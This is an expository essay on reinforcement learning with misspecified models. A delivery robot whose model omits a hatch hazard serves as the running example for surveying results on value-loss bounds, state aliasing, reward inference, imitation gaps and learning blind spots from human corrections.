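Reinforcement learning has general results on how much an agent can lose by planning with a wrong model. The best known is the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for two MDPs that have the same states and actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest difference between their rewards. Let ε_T be the largest difference between their transition probabilities, added up over all next states. For any policy, the values in the two models then differ by at most

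ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

This bound is loose, because it lets the models misplace the same amount of probability afresh at every step, until they have misplaced more than all of it. Lobel and Parr track how much the two models' predictions still overlap, and obtain

1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)),

which is the smallest bound possible. Their proof of that uses a pair of models that could almost serve as a definition of an omitted hazard. In one, an agent earns 1 at every step forever. In the other, it has a small chance at each step of dropping into a state where it earns nothing and never leaves.

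Suppose a robot's model omits a drop of this kind that has a 1 percent chance at each step, and γ is 0.99. The robot expects a value of 100 but gets about 50, so a hazard that looks negligible over one step can halve the value of a long task. The older bound on the error is 99, nearly the entire value, while the improved bound is 49.75, which equals the actual error.

These bounds compare one policy in two models, but the robot may choose a different policy from the truly best one. Lobel and Parr show that the resulting loss is at most twice the bound. The best policy may look worse in the robot's model than it really is, by at most the bound. The robot's chosen policy looks at least as good as the best policy does in that model, but it may be worth less in reality than it looks, again by at most the bound.

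For the corridors, the closest comparison to the robot's model that uses the same states is a model that gives "start" its correct averages. The short corridor is worth 8 in the robot's model and 2.2 in the corrected one. With this error of 5.8, the robot's plan can fall short of the best blind policy by at most 11.6, and it actually falls short by 1.8. This comparison leaves out the information loss because neither model separates the two kinds of morning. Copying the robot's figures of 8 and 4 onto both of the human's starting states includes that loss. The error on an open morning is then 58, the bound is 116, and the true loss is 54.

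Abel and colleagues directly bound the loss from merging states. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and, for every action, merged states differ by at most ε in the value of taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. The best policy in the coarse model then loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in any state of the fine model. This holds for any choice of weights, including a robot that puts all its weight on "shut".

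If ε is zero, as when two mornings differ only in the color of the carpet, the robot loses nothing by merging them. If an open hatch merely slowed the robot, so that the short corridor was worth 7.5 instead of 8, the bound would allow a loss of up to 1 in this one-step task. But the actual values are 8 and −50, the best and worst results in the example. When values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these two differ by 1 and the bound is 2. The largest possible loss on that scale is 1, so the theorem offers no protection here.

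The size of the possible harm matters as much as its probability. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the simulation lemma for rewards of any size, where the term for transition errors grows in proportion to the largest reward. An error of one percentage point may therefore be tolerable in a model of parcel delivery but not in a model of surgery. The robot cannot use any of these bounds to confirm that its policy is good enough, because it would need the human's model to calculate ε.

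Designers still have good reasons to merge states. Each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations, so a building with twenty hatches has more than a million possible starting states. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) favors small models because an agent with fewer states has more data on each and learns faster. It also warns that without a bound on the loss, the agent "can be arbitrarily worse off in the true environment".

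### Aliasing in longer tasks

The corridor task ends after one decision. In tasks with more decisions, a robot that merges two states can keep repeating the same mistake. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), demonstrate this with two states that look identical and two actions, A and B. A is correct in one state and B in the other. The correct action earns R and moves the agent to the other state. The wrong action earns −R and leaves the agent where it is.

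An agent that can see the state earns R at every step. An agent that must always respond to the same observation with the same action earns R at most once, because the action then becomes wrong and earns −R at every later step. With R = 10 and γ = 0.9, the possibilities compare as follows.

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Sees the state and acts correctly | 100 |
| Always takes the same action, with the luckier start | −80 |
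| Chooses A or B at random each time | 0 |
| Alternates A and B, with the unluckier start | 80 |

Since R can be any size, the loss from merging just two states has no upper limit. Singh and colleagues conclude that any hope of learning algorithms degrading gracefully as states become harder to tell apart "is unfounded".

Random choice helps in their example because it frees the agent from a state where its fixed action is wrong. It would not help the delivery robot, which would average 3.1 by tossing a coin, between the 2.2 of one corridor and the 4 of the other. Memory might help. If crews tended to leave the hatch open for a week at a time, a robot that fell on Monday would do well to go the long way on Tuesday. A blind policy may use the robot's past observations, so a longer memory can raise the best blind value and shrink the information loss.

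The best blind policy can be hard to find even with a complete model. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Michael Littman's proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. It adds that memoryless policies perform fairly well in many tasks and that some standard learning methods often find good ones. A designer may therefore recover much of the model loss in practice but be unable to show that none remains.

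### The premises

The case against the robot's plan rests on three premises:

1. The human's model correctly describes what the robot's actions lead to.
2. In some situation that really occurs, the omitted hazard makes the robot's chosen action worse than another it could take.
3. The robot and the human want the same outcomes.

The first two premises imply that the robot's plan is worse than the human's best plan by the human's standard, because the human's plan does at least as well in every situation and better in that one. The third premise rules out a difference in goals as the source of the loss.

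Good information can make up for a fairly large disagreement between the robot and the human about values, such as how bad a fall is. Suppose a designer adds the hatch to the model, but the robot rates a fall at −10. If the robot can see the hatch, it still goes the long way on days when the hatch is open, since −10 is less than 4, and earns the full 7.6. If it cannot see the hatch, it values the short corridor at 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−10) = 6.2, takes it every day, and earns 2.2 by the human's figures.

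Many omitted hazards fail the second premise. The hatch might be in a third corridor that the robot would never use. Or the hole might be shallow, so that the short corridor was worth 5 even on open days. The robot would then expect 8 and sometimes get 5, so its prediction would be wrong, but it would still be right to take the short corridor every time. Lecture slides by Hanna, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, distinguish several conditions under which states can acceptably be merged. The strictest requires the states in a group to have identical rewards and identical chances of leading to each of the other groups. A much weaker one requires only that the same action be best in every state in the group. A hazard can violate the strictest condition and still satisfy the weaker one. Separating the states would then improve the robot's forecasts without changing its route.

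The first premise is the easiest to challenge, because people worry about hazards that don't exist. Suppose a crew welded the hatch shut last month and nobody told the human. The human's model still separates two kinds of morning, but they no longer differ, and the robot's model predicts the trips correctly. The robot's plan is worth 2.2 by the human's standard but actually earns 8. Sending the robot the long way loses 4 on each day when the human wrongly believes the hatch is open, while ignoring a correct warning loses 54. Because the second loss is so much larger, deferring to the human can still be the better policy even if the human is wrong fairly often.

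The human may also be right that the hatch is a hazard but misjudge how often it is open. This does no harm if the robot can check the hatch each morning. But suppose it can't check, the hatch is open on 2 percent of days, and a designer enters the human's estimate of 10 percent. The robot then switches to the long corridor and earns 4 a trip, whereas it would have earned 6.84 with the hatch missing from its model.

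## How the robot misreads a human who avoids the hazard

The human's choice of corridor depends on the hatch, so the robot might learn from watching the human. Suppose the human makes the deliveries for a few months by driving the robot remotely. The human knows when the hatch is open and so earns the full 7.6 a trip. The robot records the route each day, but its model has the same starting state every morning, so the record shows only that the human went the short way nine times in ten and the long way one time in ten.

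A robot can use such a record in two main ways. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) distinguishes learning how an expert acts, in order to reproduce the behavior, from learning why, by inferring the expert's goal. The first is imitation and the second is inverse reinforcement learning.

### Inferring what the human wants

Ordinary planning starts with a reward function and works out how to behave. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behavior and looks for the reward function that best explains it. The robot therefore needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one, which Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, also adopt, is that people tend to pick better options but sometimes make mistakes, and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

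P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β r_θ(c′)).

Here C is the set of options, r_θ(c) is the reward of option c if the human's objective is θ, and the sum runs over C. β measures how reliably the human picks the best option. When β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the human almost always picks the best option. The robot gives each possible objective a starting probability and revises it by Bayes' rule after each choice it sees.

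Under the formula, the odds that the human takes the short corridor are exp(β × d), where d is how much more the short corridor is worth to the human than the long one. Odds of nine to one mean that β × d = ln 9, or about 2.2. The robot can work out this product from the record, but not β or d separately. If the robot trusts its own figures, d is 4 and β is 0.55, so the human seems to want a quick delivery but blunder one day in ten. If the robot instead assumes that β is 1, then d is only 2.2, so the human seems to have some liking for long corridors. Both explanations fit the record, and both are false. Under either one, the short corridor is still worth more, so the robot takes it every day and earns 2.2, as it did before it watched anyone.

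A shorter record can mislead the robot more. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses, that the human prefers the short corridor by 4 or the long one by 4, and thinks them equally likely. With β = 1, a single trip on an open day is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely under the second hypothesis, so the robot becomes 98 percent sure that the human prefers long corridors. It then takes the long corridor every day and earns 4. This is an improvement, but only by luck, because the robot would also go the long way in a building with no hatch, for no benefit.

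### Options the human did not have

To interpret a choice, the robot has to assume what else the human could have chosen. Freedman and her co-authors give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, brightly wrapped packet of peanuts because she doesn't notice the cheaper one beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes bright wrapping and high prices.

Experiments tested such errors in four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, some of which contained lava. A simulated human demonstrated the best route from a limited set. The robot, which assumed a different set, inferred the human's preferences about lava and time spent in the grid, then planned its own route. Regret is the reward this robot lost compared with one that knew the human's real options.

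| Did the human have the best option in either set? | The robot's set, compared with the human's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Smaller | 0.04 |
| Yes | Larger | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Larger | 0.228 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did no harm. The high mean in the last row comes from a few bad cases, with regret as high as 24.7. In a typical bad case, the human had only poor routes to choose from and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained that route and several shorter ones with less lava, but nothing worse, so the robot inferred that the human wanted to spend a long time walking through lava.

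The delivery robot's error belongs in that last row. On an open day, the human can either fall into the hatch or go the long way, but the robot thinks the choice was between a quick delivery and a slow one. The robot's set of options therefore includes a best option, the quick delivery, that the human didn't have, and it omits the fall. The human also picks the option the robot considers worse, which is the condition for the robot to learn the opposite of the truth.

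Freedman and her co-authors suggest giving the robot a generous set of options. If the delivery robot's set included the fall, its error would move up a row in the table, but the robot cannot list an outcome that its model cannot describe. They also recommend that a robot switch to some safe policy when a person does something it thought impossible, but this wouldn't help either, because the robot considers the long corridor a possible choice.

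### When none of the robot's explanations fits

A robot can check whether any of its hypotheses explains the human's behavior well, in addition to finding the one that explains it best. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to do this for a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. In the paper's example, a person pushes the arm away because it is too close to her. The robot has no variable for its distance from people, but the push also changes the arm's height above the table. An ordinary learning method would conclude that she wanted the arm closer to the table.

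Their robot estimates β for each push instead of assuming a value. It calculates the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about, such as height above the table, and compares it with the actual push:

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where u is the actual push, u\* is the gentlest one and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. If the person wanted the arm lower and pushed it straight down, the two pushes nearly match and β is high. If she pushed it mostly sideways, β is low, and she probably had something else in mind. The lower the estimate, the less the robot changes its objective.

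In a study with 12 participants, when people corrected something this robot had no variable for, it ended up closer to the desired behavior than a robot that learned from every push in full. When it had the variable, the two performed about equally well. However, the researchers had to calibrate the method with pushes they already knew the robot did or did not have the relevant variable for.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to complete demonstrations. A simulated demonstrator moved a cup while keeping it away from a person's body, which the robot's model did not cover. The robot's belief ended up spread almost evenly over all the objectives it could represent, with β at its lowest values. The paper proposes that a robot in this position might stop and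 ask for clarification or disregard the input.

This test would probably miss the hatch, because the hatch is open only one day in ten and the record looks like that of a person who wants speed and occasionally makes a mistake. If the hatch were open half the time, the human would take each corridor equally often, and the estimate of β would be zero. The 2020 paper notes that a robot may mistake a missing variable for slight noise, especially if it has many hypotheses to choose from. The proposed remedy is much more human input, and more varied input. More months of the same deliveries would not help, because the ratio would stay at nine to one.

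Varied input would let the robot tell that something other than carelessness was causing the detours, though not what it was. Suppose building work makes the long corridor slower, so that it is worth 0 instead of 4. The short corridor's advantage in the robot's model doubles to 8, and a human who took the long way only by mistake, with β still at 0.55, would now do so about one day in 82. The real human would still do so one day in ten, since even 0 is far better than −50.

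Ignoring unexplained input is also riskier here than for the arm. The arm would keep moving a cup too close to someone, who could push the arm again, while the delivery robot would keep using the short corridor.

### Blaming the human's beliefs

Someone who seems to act irrationally may instead be mistaken about how the world works. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method for inferring such mistakes. The method takes people's actions on tasks with known rewards and searches for the transition function that would make those actions close to optimal. It can then use that function to infer what the same people want in new tasks.

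They tested it with 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. People played as though the game ran more slowly than it did, and often crashed. The assistance system used the inferred beliefs to work out where a player was trying to go next, then chose the action that would actually lead there. With its help, players landed more often and crashed less.

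The method assumes that the system knows the true transition function, so it treats any mismatch with the human's beliefs as the human's mistake. If the delivery robot used its own model as the truth, it would take the human's accurate belief about the short corridor for an error to correct. It would also have trouble finding a belief that fits the human's route, because the route varies from day to day and the method assumes that a person's beliefs do not.

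When the human steers toward the long corridor, the robot infers that the human wants to reach "delivered". In its model, both corridors are certain to lead there, so it would treat the short one as an equally good way to carry out the human's intention. Nothing in the method would prevent the robot from overriding the detour and driving into the hatch.

### Copying the human's route

Imitation avoids guessing at the human's motives. In its simplest form, behavioral cloning, the robot learns to take each action as often as the expert did in the same situation. Every morning looks the same to the delivery robot, so it learns to choose at random, taking the short corridor 90 percent of the time and the long one 10 percent. It earns 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.38 a trip on average. This is far below the human's 7.6, and also below the 4 it would earn by always taking the long corridor. If it always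 took the short corridor, the human's most common route, it would earn 2.2.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) defines the imitation gap as the difference between an expert's policy and the policy a student learns by copying it. The paper proves that a student with unlimited capacity to learn will respond to each observation with the expert's average behavior across all the states that produce that observation. More demonstrations only make the student's estimate of that average more accurate.

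Their "poisoned doors" task shows how bad the average can be. An agent faces several doors. The first hides a reward of 1 but opens only with a fixed code, which the agent has to discover by trial and error. The others open freely. One of them, chosen at random each time, hides a reward of 2, and each of the rest hides a penalty of 2. The expert knows which door hides the reward of 2 and opens it. A student that copies the expert learns to open one of the free doors at random. With four doors, this earns an average of −2/3, whereas entering the code would earn 1 every time.

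Weihs and colleagues trained agents on this task with several methods and, for each method, reported the expected reward from the best of ten randomly chosen settings.

| Training method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation alone | −0.59 |
| Imitation combined with trial and error | −0.17 |
| Methods based on recorded demonstrations | −0.09 |
| Trial and error alone | 0 |
| ADVISOR | 1 |

The ADVISOR method trains a second network to predict the expert's action from what the student can see. The student imitates the expert where this network succeeds and learns from rewards where it fails, because the expert must then be using information that the student lacks. The delivery robot could use this test, since nothing in its observations would let it predict the human's detours. But it would then have to learn from the rewards of its own trips, and it would fall into the hatch on some of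 them.

### Teachers who know less

The robot would do better to copy a human who knew about the hatch but, like the robot, couldn't see whether it was open. That human would always take the long way, and a robot that copied this would earn 4 instead of 2.38.

The effect is stronger if the robot can also crawl down the short corridor. Crawling is then the best policy for a robot that can't see the hatch, at 5.7. But a human who can see the hatch never crawls, because walking normally is better when the hatch is shut and the long corridor is better when it is open, so the robot would never see a demonstration of what it should do.

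*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) includes a task in which the teacher sees more than the student imitating it. An agent must cross a grid with hidden obstacles. The teacher, itself a trained program, sees every neighboring square, while the student sees only the three in front of it. The student could look around by turning, but it doesn't learn to because the teacher never needs to turn. The teacher always succeeded, but students that cloned it succeeded only 12 percent of the time. In two other tasks with hidden information, cloning succeeded 24 and 28 percent of the time. When given the teacher's observations, students trained by ordinary imitation did about as well as the teacher, which confirms that missing information caused the failures.

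Their method, RAIL, restricts the teacher while it is still learning. It trains two networks to convert the teacher's and the student's observations into a shared code that keeps only what both can observe, and the teacher has to choose its actions based on that code. Students trained this way succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in the three tasks. In one task, the teacher knew which of four corners was the target. A separate network predicted the target from the teacher's code with 25.4 percent accuracy, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

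Another approach penalizes the teacher for behavior the student can't copy, but *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) warns that changing the teacher's reward can disrupt its learning or encourage it to exploit flaws in the new reward. For robots that search for objects indoors, *Racing the Clock* (2026) instead varies the teacher's information, comparing a planner with full information to one that has to search room by room.

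A teacher trained in simulation cannot discover that crawling is worthwhile unless the simulation includes the hatch. These methods therefore help with a hazard the robot cannot observe only if the designer knows about it and includes it in the simulation.

The designer can instead hide the information from a human teacher. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, had people teach a robot arm to insert pegs into holes by remote control. Some demonstrators saw the whole camera image, while others saw it with the shape of the hole masked and had to work by trial and error. After training on square and star-shaped pegs, robots that copied the sighted demonstrators inserted two unfamiliar shapes 20 and 17 percent of the time, compared with 100 and 96 percent for robots that copied the "blindfolded" demonstrators.

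The robots in this experiment saw the unmasked images, so they knew more than the demonstrators, who saw masked ones. This is the opposite of the hatch case. The robots benefited because the demonstrations contained exploratory movements that work for any shape. Hiding too much from the demonstrators is harmful. When heavy visual noise replaced the mask, the demonstrators succeeded only 58 percent of the time, and the robots performed worse.

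### When the human's choice is a useful signal

A detour that misleads the original robot can help a robot whose model includes the hatch. Suppose this second robot cannot see the hatch but can watch which way the human walks before it sets out. The human goes the long way whenever the hatch is open and, for unrelated reasons, on 5 percent of the days it is shut. If the robot sees the human go the long way, it should raise the probability of an open hatch from 0.1 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 0.69. Its best policy is to take whichever route the human takes, which earns an average of 7.42.

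Assistance games build on this kind of inference. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that repeats over many rounds. In each round, the human observes a state hidden from the assistant and acts. The assistant sees only the human's action and responds. Both then receive a reward that depends on the state and both actions.

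The delivery task fits this format if the human puts the parcel in the robot's upper or lower tray each morning. The trays have no agreed meaning at first, but the human might use the upper tray on open days, and the robot could learn from the rewards to take the long corridor when the parcel is there. Once they settle on a code, they earn 7.6. The robot doesn't have to know what the code refers to, but the game must have a variable for what only the human knows, and the robot's choice of corridor must depend on the tray. The original robot has no reason to take the tray into account, because in its model every morning is the same.

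A good code is hard to find in larger games because the number of possible pairs of policies grows exponentially. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms for both players that run in polynomial time and, in the long run, earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best pair of fixed policies would have earned. The human's algorithm changes policy rarely and the assistant's adapts quickly, so the assistant can keep up. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every game, assuming that two classes of computational problem are different, as most experts believe.

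The guarantee is weak when one outcome is disastrous. It applies to rewards between 0 and 1, so a fall counts as 0 and a quick delivery as 1. On that scale, 63 percent of the best result corresponds to an average reward of about −13.6 per trip, much worse than the 2.2 a robot gets by ignoring the human. A designer could solve this game exactly, though, since it has only 16 pairs of policies.

The theorem also requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm and treat the choice of tray as a message. The human in the corridor example has no reason to send a message, because they believe the robot already knows about the hatch. Even if the human were willing, the robot would have to learn the code from rewards, so it might fall a few times before it learned what the upper tray means.

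## Learning from corrections where the model fails

A robot that fell into the hatch a few times would have evidence that its model was wrong. What it learned from the falls would depend on which explanations the model allowed.

### What experience alone teaches

Economists have worked out where this kind of learning ends up. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe a learner with a set of hypotheses about what its actions lead to, none of which has to be true. It revises their probabilities by Bayes' rule and takes whichever action then looks best. If its behavior settles down, its belief concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, where the distance of a hypothesis θ is

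K(θ) = Σ σ(x) Σ Q(y | x) ln [Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x)].

The sums run over actions x and results y. Q gives the true probability of each result, Q_θ gives its probability under the hypothesis, and σ(x) is how often the learner takes action x. An action it never takes has no weight, so experience doesn't correct its beliefs about that action. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the learner's behavior is optimal given its belief, and its belief is the best available fit to the data this behavior produces. Esponda and Pouzo prove that behavior can settle only on such an equilibrium.

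This theory does not cover the original delivery robot, because it excludes learners whose every hypothesis rules out something that really happens. Suppose instead that the robot's model includes failed trips, worth −50, but attributes them to motor trouble that is equally likely in both corridors. The robot takes the short corridor every day, fails one day in ten, and concludes that the failure rate is 10 percent. It then correctly values the short corridor at 2.2 but wrongly values the long one at 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−50) = −1.4. It therefore keeps taking the short corridor, and later falls confirm its estimate.

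Trying the long corridor more often wouldn't help. If the robot alternated between the corridors, it would fail on one trip in twenty and value the short corridor at 5.1 and the long one at 1.3. It would prefer the short one at any failure rate below 100 percent, because its model applies the same rate to both. Esponda and Pouzo point out that a learner with a wrong model can keep its false beliefs even if it never stops experimenting.

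One of their examples is an instructor who praises good performances and criticizes bad ones, though neither affects what the student does next. Students tend to do better after an unusually bad performance and worse after an unusually good one because unusual performances seldom repeat. An instructor who overlooks this will conclude that criticism works and praise backfires, and will criticize too much. A similar mistake can happen in tasks with many steps. In *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2015), a worker doesn't realize that layoffs are more likely when new jobs are scarce. She becomes too pessimistic about finding work and accepts wages that are too low.

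### Marking the place without knowing the reason

If a person stops the robot at the entrance to the short corridor, the robot can record that its action there was wrong, even if none of its hypotheses explains why. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues developed a way to learn from such records in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and extended it in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020).

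Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learned to drive in a simulator with no emergency vehicles. The car can't tell an ambulance from a big white car, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. More practice in the simulator can't fix this, and neither can a new rule for big white cars, since the car would then pull over for all of them. They propose that the car keep its policy but learn where not to trust it, and ask for help there.

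They call such a place a blind spot. Let π be the robot's policy and φ(s) the state that the real situation s looks like to the robot. Let A(s, a) be 1 if action a is unacceptable in s, and 0 if it is acceptable. The robot's state o is then a blind spot if

there is at least one real situation s with φ(s) = o and A(s, π(o)) = 1.

The delivery robot's only starting state is a blind spot, because on some mornings its choice of the short corridor is unacceptable.

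A state is a blind spot if the robot's action is unacceptable in at least one of the situations that look like that state. A single accurate "unacceptable" label therefore proves that the state is a blind spot, but an "acceptable" label shows only that the action was fine in one of those situations. If the hatch is open one day in ten, the chance that the delivery robot hears no complaint in 20 trips is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, and it takes 44 trips to bring this below 1 percent. If the hatch were open one day in a thousand, reaching the same level would take about 4,600 trips.

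A mistaken complaint also has a lasting effect. If the human stops the robot because of a hatch that a crew has welded shut, the robot will mark a harmless starting state as a blind spot and keep that mark no matter how many good trips follow. It will then ask unnecessary questions.

### Five kinds of feedback

Constant supervision is expensive, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues compare corrections with four other ways of obtaining labels.

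| Feedback | How situations arise | When the robot records "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | The robot does the task | The person objects to its action |
| Demonstrations | The person does the task | The robot would have acted differently |
| Reviewed demonstrations | The person does the task | The robot would have acted differently, and the person says that would have been unacceptable |
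| Random situations | By chance | The robot would have acted differently from the person |
| Judged random situations | By chance | The person says the robot's action would be unacceptable |

Aliasing affects all five. The person labels a real situation, but the robot can only record the label under the state it perceives. Different situations can look identical to the robot, so one state may receive conflicting labels. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this state representation noise.

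When the human gives demonstrations or acts in random situations without judging the robot's own choices, the data contain action mismatch noise, because two different actions can both be acceptable. If the human takes the long corridor on a safe day to drop off a letter, the robot wrongly records its own, different route as "unacceptable". The more tolerant the person is, the more often this happens.

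Corrections and demonstrations also give a biased sample of situations, because corrections come from situations the robot's policy reaches and demonstrations from those the person reaches. Feedback on randomly drawn situations avoids this bias, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues include it mainly for comparison, since people don't teach robots that way.

### From labels to questions

The robot first has to decide what a mixed set of labels says about a state. A majority vote would declare the delivery robot's starting state safe, by nine to one. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead use the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a 1979 method for estimating how often observers make errors. It is a form of expectation maximization, which alternates between guessing the hidden facts and estimating the rates that would explain the data:

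1. For each state, take the share of "unacceptable" labels as a first guess at the probability that it is a blind spot.
2. From these guesses, estimate what fraction of all states are blind spots, and how often blind spots and safe states receive each label.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability for each state, then repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

With corrections, a safe state never receives an "unacceptable" label, so the algorithm can fix that rate at zero in advance. Suppose it estimates that 20 percent of states are blind spots and that a blind spot is labeled "unacceptable" one time in ten. After ten "acceptable" labels and no "unacceptable" ones, the probability that a state is a blind spot falls from 20 percent to 8 percent. One "unacceptable" label would raise it to 100 percent.

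Demonstrations do not provide that certainty. Suppose the robot and the person choose different actions 5 percent of the time in safe states and 15 percent of the time in blind spots. Two differences in 20 demonstrations would raise the probability that the state is a blind spot only from 20 percent to 23 percent.

The next step extends these results to states that nobody has labeled. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, learns to predict blind spots from the features the robot can observe. Because blind spots are rare, a classifier could score well by labeling every state safe. The method therefore oversamples blind spots, repeating them in the training data until the two classes balance. This makes the classifier predict too many blind spots, so the method sets aside 30 percent of the data and picks a cutoff at which the share of those states flagged matches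 the share of blind spots estimated in the Dawid–Skene step.

While working, the robot asks a person what to do whenever a state's predicted probability exceeds the cutoff. It follows the answer and then returns to its own policy. This version doesn't weigh the burden of asking a question against the harm of making a mistake.

### Results in two games

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in modified versions of two video games. In *Catcher*, the player moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The robot trained with good fruit only, but in the "real" version bad fruit sometimes falls on the right side of the screen. The robot cannot tell it from good fruit, and loses 100 points for being directly under it. In *Flappy Bird*, the player flies a bird between pipes. The robot learned to approach them from high up, but in the real version some pipes are copper. The robot cannot tell these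 from steel pipes, and loses 100 points for flying high near them.

A program took the place of the person. Its strict setting accepted only the best action, and its lenient setting rejected only the more serious mistakes.

The Dawid–Skene step did much better than a majority vote on random situations, where the vote labeled most states safe. With demonstrations and a lenient person, the step did no better than the vote. The table gives the whole method's results with a lenient person. The F1 score measures how well the method identified blind spots among states it had no labels for, and a perfect score is 1.

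| What the robot learned from | F1 score, *Catcher* | Reward, *Flappy Bird* | How often it asked, *Flappy Bird* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, never asks | – | −316 | 0% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.15 | −373 | 5% |
| Demonstrations | 0.27 | −186 | 23% |
| Corrections | 0.52 | −125 | 14% |
| Nothing, always asks | – | 13 | 100% |

In random situations, F1 scores were 0.70 when the person judged the robot's action and 0.83 when the robot only compared actions. Corrections were the best of the realistic kinds of feedback and recovered more than half of the reward lost by never asking, but the robot still did far worse than if it had always asked.

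Reviewing the demonstrations made the robot do worse than if it had never asked. A good player flies low near copper pipes from the start, so the demonstrations contain no examples of flying high there. Early in the approach, the robot's action differed from the player's but was still acceptable, and the review correctly marked those states as safe. The robot therefore did not ask, flew high, and reached states that no demonstration covered. Without the review, it would have treated every difference from the player's action as a warning and asked early enough to avoid the danger. With a strict person, who objected to those early differences too, all three kinds of feedback did better than never asking, with rewards between −198 and −147.

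Corrections also leave the worst places unlabeled, because the person steers the robot away before it reaches them. The robot may then not recognize the danger if it starts a task in one of those places. In the 2020 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues had the robot estimate where it would have gone next and extend each "unacceptable" label a few steps along that path. This raised its reward in both games. Adding some corrections to a fixed set of demonstrations also helped.

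The same paper shows that a robot can get better at identifying blind spots and still perform worse. When the demonstrator in *Catcher* chose at random among acceptable actions instead of always taking the best one, the Dawid–Skene step's accuracy rose from 48 to 93 percent, but the robot's reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. The algorithm had underestimated how common blind spots were, so the cutoff was too high and the robot asked about half as often. Results were better than with varied demonstrations alone when a third of the labeling budget went to optimal demonstrations, to estimate how common blind spots were, and the rest went to varied ones.

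No human users took part in these experiments. Real people react late, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge, so a robot might attach a correction to the wrong moment. The human in the corridor example would also have to be watching and close enough to intervene when the robot turned toward the open hatch.

### When nothing visible goes with the hazard

The method assumes that blind spots correlate with features the robot can see. For example, a car may have no concept of an ambulance, but it can see that a vehicle is large and white, as ambulances tend to be. *Catcher* satisfies this assumption by design, because bad fruit falls only on the right and the robot can see where each fruit is.

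The corridor example doesn't satisfy this condition. If every morning looks the same, the robot can learn only that its starting state is a blind spot. It will then ask every day and earn 7.6 a trip, minus the penalty for asking. This is much better than 2.2, but the robot has not learned when to ask, and a designer could have given it the same rule without any labels.

A feature that is only partly correlated with the hazard may not be enough either. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (2019), Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues remark that if a feature detects 30 percent of ambulances, their method can learn to hand control to a person in those cases. Suppose a maintenance van is parked outside on 30 percent of the days when the hatch is open, and never on other days. A robot that asks only when it sees the van earns 0.9 × 8 + 0.03 × 4 + 0.07 × (−50) = 3.82 on average. That is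 better than 2.2, but slightly worse than always taking the long corridor without asking. Mornings without a van are also blind spots by the formal definition, and a single correction on one of them should make the robot ask every day.

The assumption can also fail without the robot being able to notice. Suppose it learns from corrections in ten buildings where every hatch is in a corridor with a metal floor. It collects thousands of "acceptable" labels in carpeted corridors and learns that carpet is safe, which is true in those buildings. In the eleventh building, the hatch is under a carpet. The robot doesn't ask, and more labels from the first ten buildings would only have made it more confident.

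### When the human has blind spots too

The 2019 paper drops the assumption that the person is always right. In its driving example, the car has never encountered an ambulance, while the human recognizes ambulances but isn't comfortable driving among large trucks. The car's sensors also pick up more features than before, and it ignores some of them only because they made no difference in the simulator. The delivery robot would be in this position if its camera registered the open hatch but it had learned in training to ignore that part of the image.

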